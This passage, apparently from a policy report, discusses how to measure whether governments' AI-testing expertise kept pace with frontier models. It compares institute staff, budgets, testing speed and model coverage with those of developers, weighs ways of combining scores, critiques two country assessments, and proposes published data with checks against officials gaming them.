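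Judging how soon AI will find more weaknesses is a newer skill, because it requires knowledge of the models as well as the mathematics. The way the news reached government may also be new. To find out, a researcher could ask which office the companies contacted first, whether it existed in 2022, and when the people who checked the findings joined the government. If the companies went straight to cryptographers with twenty years at the NSA, the government was relying on expertise it already had, even though the discoveries came from a new source.

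## How to compare government with a moving frontier and combine the measures

Britain's science department had 14 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, and UK AISI had over 100 technical staff in March 2026. That is a sevenfold rise, but the models they had to judge also improved. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubled every eight months. At that rate, it grew about twelvefold over the same 29 months (2<sup>29/8</sup> ≈ 12.3). By this measure, the government's expertise grew but fell behind the models, because it had about 40 percent fewer staff relative to task length than in 2023.

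This comparison is crude, because a task twice as long doesn't need twice as many testers, and software now does some of their work. Four other measures compare government with the frontier more directly:

- government technical staff per safety researcher at the main developers
- the government's testing budget as a share of what developers spend on similar tests
- the number of days between a model's release and a government result
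- the share of frontier models that the government tested.

### Staff compared with developers' safety teams

Two published counts of developers' safety staff give very different results. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, estimates the number of full-time technical safety researchers at each organisation from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. Its estimates are 40 for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI, a total of 85. The same method gives 50 for UK AISI.

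The other count comes from a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), which makes what it calls a rough estimate of safety staff at the leading companies. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the estimate at about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

| Comparison | UK AISI | Developers | UK AISI staff per developer employee |
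|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers, both from the 2025 post | 50 | 85 | 0.59 |
| UK AISI's own 2026 figure and the 2025 post | 100 | 85 | 1.18 |
| UK AISI's own figure and Olson's count | 100 | 373 | 0.27 |
| UK AISI's own figure and all employees | 100 | 11,000 | 0.01 |

Someone could use these figures to report that the institute has more safety researchers than three leading developers combined, or about a quarter as many as four combined. Most of the difference probably comes from how each source defines safety staff. OpenAI has 15 safety researchers in the 2025 post and about 200 safety staff in Olson's count, and a few months of hiring can hardly explain that gap.

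The second row is the least reliable because it combines two methods. The 2025 post counts 50 technical staff at UK AISI, but the institute had about 90 that August. The post's author conceded that the company figures might also be too low, partly because they leave out people who work on safety only some of the time. If the method misses about half the staff at every organisation, the ratio of 0.59 is still roughly right.

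The British figure is uncertain too. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports "roughly 100 employees" in total, but the institute had about 250 in August 2025. The newspaper may have counted only technical staff.

To see whether Britain caught up, a researcher would need the same count for 2023, which nobody seems to have made. If the four developers had more than about 52 safety staff in autumn 2023 (373 × 14 ÷ 100), the ratio was below 0.27 then and Britain has since gained on them.

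Britain probably gained on the developers in number of people, although the length of the tasks its testers had to assess grew faster than its team. The 2025 post estimates that the number of technical safety researchers in the whole field grew by 21 percent a year. A reader of the post put growth among researchers who work on making models more capable at 30 to 40 percent a year. Even at 40 percent, their number would have little more than doubled in 29 months, while the British team grew sevenfold.

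The American center's estimated 17 to 35 staff equal 5 to 9 percent of the developers' 373. There is no good estimate of its staff in 2023 or 2024, so its trend is unknown.

A common definition of whom to count would help more than another estimate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes a company survey with nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. A similar survey could ask every company how many people, as of a given date, were spending at least half their time testing models or safeguards, and the testing institutes could answer the same question.

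### Money, speed and coverage

The budget ratio is the hardest to calculate because developers do not seem to publish comparable spending. The pay of their safety staff gives a rough lower limit on that spending. At the base salaries that Gardhouse and colleagues found in leading companies' European offices, 373 people would cost between $90 million and $157 million a year. UK AISI's whole budget of about $88 million is between 56 and 98 percent of that. The true percentage is probably much lower, because the calculation leaves out computing and pay in company shares. But some of the 373 may not test models, so this range is uncertain too.

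Comparing how much computing power each side allows for the same test is more useful, because a tester who sets a lower limit may report that a model is less capable. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the UK institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 appeared seven days after the model's release. UK AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra about a week before the launch but published its report up to two weeks after the launch. When measuring speed, the date testing finished matters if the purpose is to inform the developer or ministers, and the publication date matters if it is to inform the public.

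An average delay can also omit models the government never tested. Suppose ten frontier models come out in a year, and an institute reports on four within a week and never tests the other six. Its average delay is under seven days, which looks excellent. The share of models with a result within 30 days is a fairer measure, and it is 40 percent.

Calculating the share of frontier models tested requires a list of those models, and there is no agreed one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from an international organisation based in Beijing, defines frontier AI by ability and sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. This definition can still apply as the frontier moves, but it doesn't give researchers a list of models to count.

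AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in the two years to December 2025. That covers at least 75 percent of the frontier systems released in that time if developers released 40, but only about 15 percent if they released 200. The figure is also "more than 30" in the science department's accounts to March 2026, so readers can't tell how many systems the institute added in between.

One solution is to fix the list of models by a rule that nobody can adjust afterwards, such as including the most capable new model from each of ten named developers every half-year, which gives at most 20 models a year. The rule would miss a dangerous model from an unlisted company, so an outside panel should be able to add models.

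### Three ways to combine scores

A government may do well on some measures and badly on others. Suppose that, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score, it gets 0.8 for people, 0.6 for access to models, 0.7 for findings and 0.1 for use of findings in decisions.

- The arithmetic mean is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.1) ÷ 4 = 0.55.
- The geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 0.43.
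- The minimum is 0.1.

The arithmetic mean suits questions about how much a government has built overall, because strength in one area can offset weakness in another. The geometric mean suits questions about how well the whole process works, since experts can't produce findings without access, and findings achieve little if nobody uses them. The minimum suits questions about what to fix first, or whether one weak point could let a dangerous model through. But it ignores every score except the lowest, so a government that scored 0.1 on all four measures would get the same result as one that scored 0.1 on one measure and higher on the rest.

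The choice also affects which improvements a government has reason to make.

| Change to the invented scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.1 |
| People rise from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.1 |
| Use rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Use left out | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.6 |

Under the arithmetic mean, hiring more people raises the score as much as getting ministers to read the findings. Hiring is easier, so a government judged this way would probably choose to hire. The last row measures only what the experts can do, so it is the right score to use if the question is whether expertise grew.

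Secrecy makes a combined score much less informative. If nobody outside government knows how much officials use the findings, the true score for use could be anything from 0 to 1. The arithmetic mean then lies between 0.53 and 0.78, and the geometric mean between 0 and 0.76.

Each score also needs a concrete meaning before anyone multiplies it. A 0.8 for people could mean that 80 of the 100 experts needed are in post. It should not mean "good" on a scale of impressions, because the gap between "fair" and "good" may differ from the gap between "good" and "excellent". Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own five-point scale but still average the points. A statistical model like Bednar's could estimate the weights from the data, but it needs many agencies to compare, and only a few AI testing institutes exist.

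Publishing a profile that shows each score separately avoids most of these problems. The Future of Life Institute does this for companies, grading them in six areas as well as overall. In summer 2026 Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. Someone who saw only the overall grade wouldn't know that it did not lead in the sixth.

The main objection to a profile is that politicians can quote whichever score they like. A single number makes this harder, and whoever calculates it has to state the weights. A government that needs a single number, for example for a budget decision, should choose the formula before anyone calculates the scores and publish the profile with the result.

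### What two country assessments would miss

The World Internet Conference's report assesses how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote it with outside contributors. It covers six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes-or-no questions. The researchers used public documents available by 31 August 2026 and left out military uses of AI.

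Each country gets one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D. The top tiers usually require several things at once, which is stricter than adding up points. For example, a country can't reach tier S for its laws on AI unless it has taken a decision against a specific product, even if it has published many strategies. The World Internet Conference also chose not to calculate overall country scores or rankings.

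Across the 24 countries, 51 percent of the ratings for institutions and organisation were in the top two tiers, compared with 34 percent for technical safety and evaluation. Only seven countries reached those tiers on the indicator for governments' own resources and ability to implement policy. This fits the evidence that governments find it easier to set up a body than to staff it with experts.

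But none of the 130 questions is about how many technical staff a government has, and some give a country credit for its companies' work. A country reaches tier A for red teaming if "domestic institutions" have published attack tests of specific models and evaluations of whole systems or agents. The sources for this indicator include companies' system cards, so the United States could probably qualify through OpenAI and Anthropic even if its government employed no testers.

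The assessment would also be slow to detect losses of expertise. It counts actions since January 2024, so a test report from that year could still count in a country's favor in August 2026, after everyone who wrote it had left. EU rules count for France, Germany and Italy, but the report does not rate the EU itself, so it has no separate entry for the AI Office's staff. The assessment also lacks a 2022 baseline. A researcher could answer the same 130 questions from documents that existed in 2022, but the comparison would mostly show new laws and institutions.

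Prabhakar and colleagues ask about expertise more directly. One item in their framework for scoring national AI policies, "Resources and Expertise", covers the oversight body's funding and staff, and its technical, legal and ethical knowledge. A policy gets 1 point if it mentions none of these, and 5 if it guarantees substantial long-term funding, requires high-level expertise and includes plans to recruit, keep and train people.

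With the default weights, the item counts for only 1/120 of the total, or 0.83 percent, because its criterion has four items, its category has six criteria, and there are five categories. A country that went from 1 to 5 on this item would raise its overall score by only 0.03 on the five-point scale. Another item, on the staff needed to carry out the policy, counts for 1/90.

The method scores policies as written, so a government could get full marks for experts it never hires, and the EU AI Office's long vacancies would not have lowered its score. The researchers acknowledge that their method may also underrate a body that works well without detailed published rules. They label a provision "not scorable" when they can't tell from their search whether it exists. In the World Internet Conference's assessment, a missing document counts as a "no", although according to the report the arrangement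 may still exist.

The table shows how the two methods would probably respond to four changes.

| Change | World Internet Conference | Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Half of an institute's testers leave | no change | no change |
| A law promises 100 experts, but nobody hires them | little or no change | higher score |
| A secret agency gets much better at testing models | no change | no change |
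| A company publishes more tests of its own models | possibly higher | no change |

The Government AI Readiness Index, which Prabhakar and colleagues describe, assesses how well 195 governments can use AI for public benefit. The OECD's AI index covers areas including research, infrastructure and policy, though the OECD itself cautions that comparable data are limited (Xavier 2026, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*). These larger indices may help identify countries that lack a law or an institution, but none can show whether officials became better at judging frontier models.

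### The data governments would have to publish

Governments already hold most of the data needed for a sound measurement. But officials could manipulate any item once their budget or reputation depended on it, so each item needs a check.

| What to publish each year | How officials could game it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in post, arrivals and departures, with loaned staff and contractors listed separately | give other staff technical titles, or hire just before the count | a fixed definition and a monthly average |
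| The number of people who have led a test, by type of risk | name several leaders for each test | allow one leader per test |
| Spending on staff, computing and contracts, and the computing limit for each test | label other research as testing | audited accounts |
| Every model on a fixed list, with the dates of access, release, test and publication | run a token test, or leave difficult models off the list | an outside panel sets the list and a minimum test |
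| Flaws found, how serious they were, whether the developer knew, and whether a repeat attack failed | split one flaw into five | outside experts rate a sample |
| The share of claims in major decisions that government produced or checked | count reading a company's report as a check | auditors trace a sample of claims |
| Dated expert advice and the decision that followed | write the advice after the decision | an auditor receives a copy first |
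| Results of exercises in which staff look for planted errors | tell staff about the errors beforehand | an outside body sets a new exercise each year |

The checks require money and staff time, which matters most for small institutes. A center with 20 employees could spend a large part of its year on reporting. To reduce this work, it could publish the staff figures and the list of models every year and the other items every second or third year.

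Some of the data would also help an attacker. If an institute revealed that it had only one expert on biological weapons, a foreign intelligence service would know whom to target. Small teams could publish combined figures and give the details to an auditor with security clearance. The auditor could also inspect the secret agencies and publish a short judgement, such as whether the number of people able to test frontier models had risen, fallen or stayed about the same.

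Developers would also have to publish their safety staff numbers and testing budgets, because the relative measures depend on them. They could game these figures in the same ways, for example by counting everyone who filters harmful content as a safety researcher. A government that wants comparable figures would have to set the definitions itself.

Reconstructing the 2022 baseline is the most urgent task. Payroll records and job descriptions from that year probably still exist, and many of the people who could explain what each job involved can still be reached. But Britain has since broken up its science department, and thousands of American technologists have left government, so the work will get harder each year. A small team of auditors could do this for a few important agencies by applying today's definition of a technical expert to the old records.
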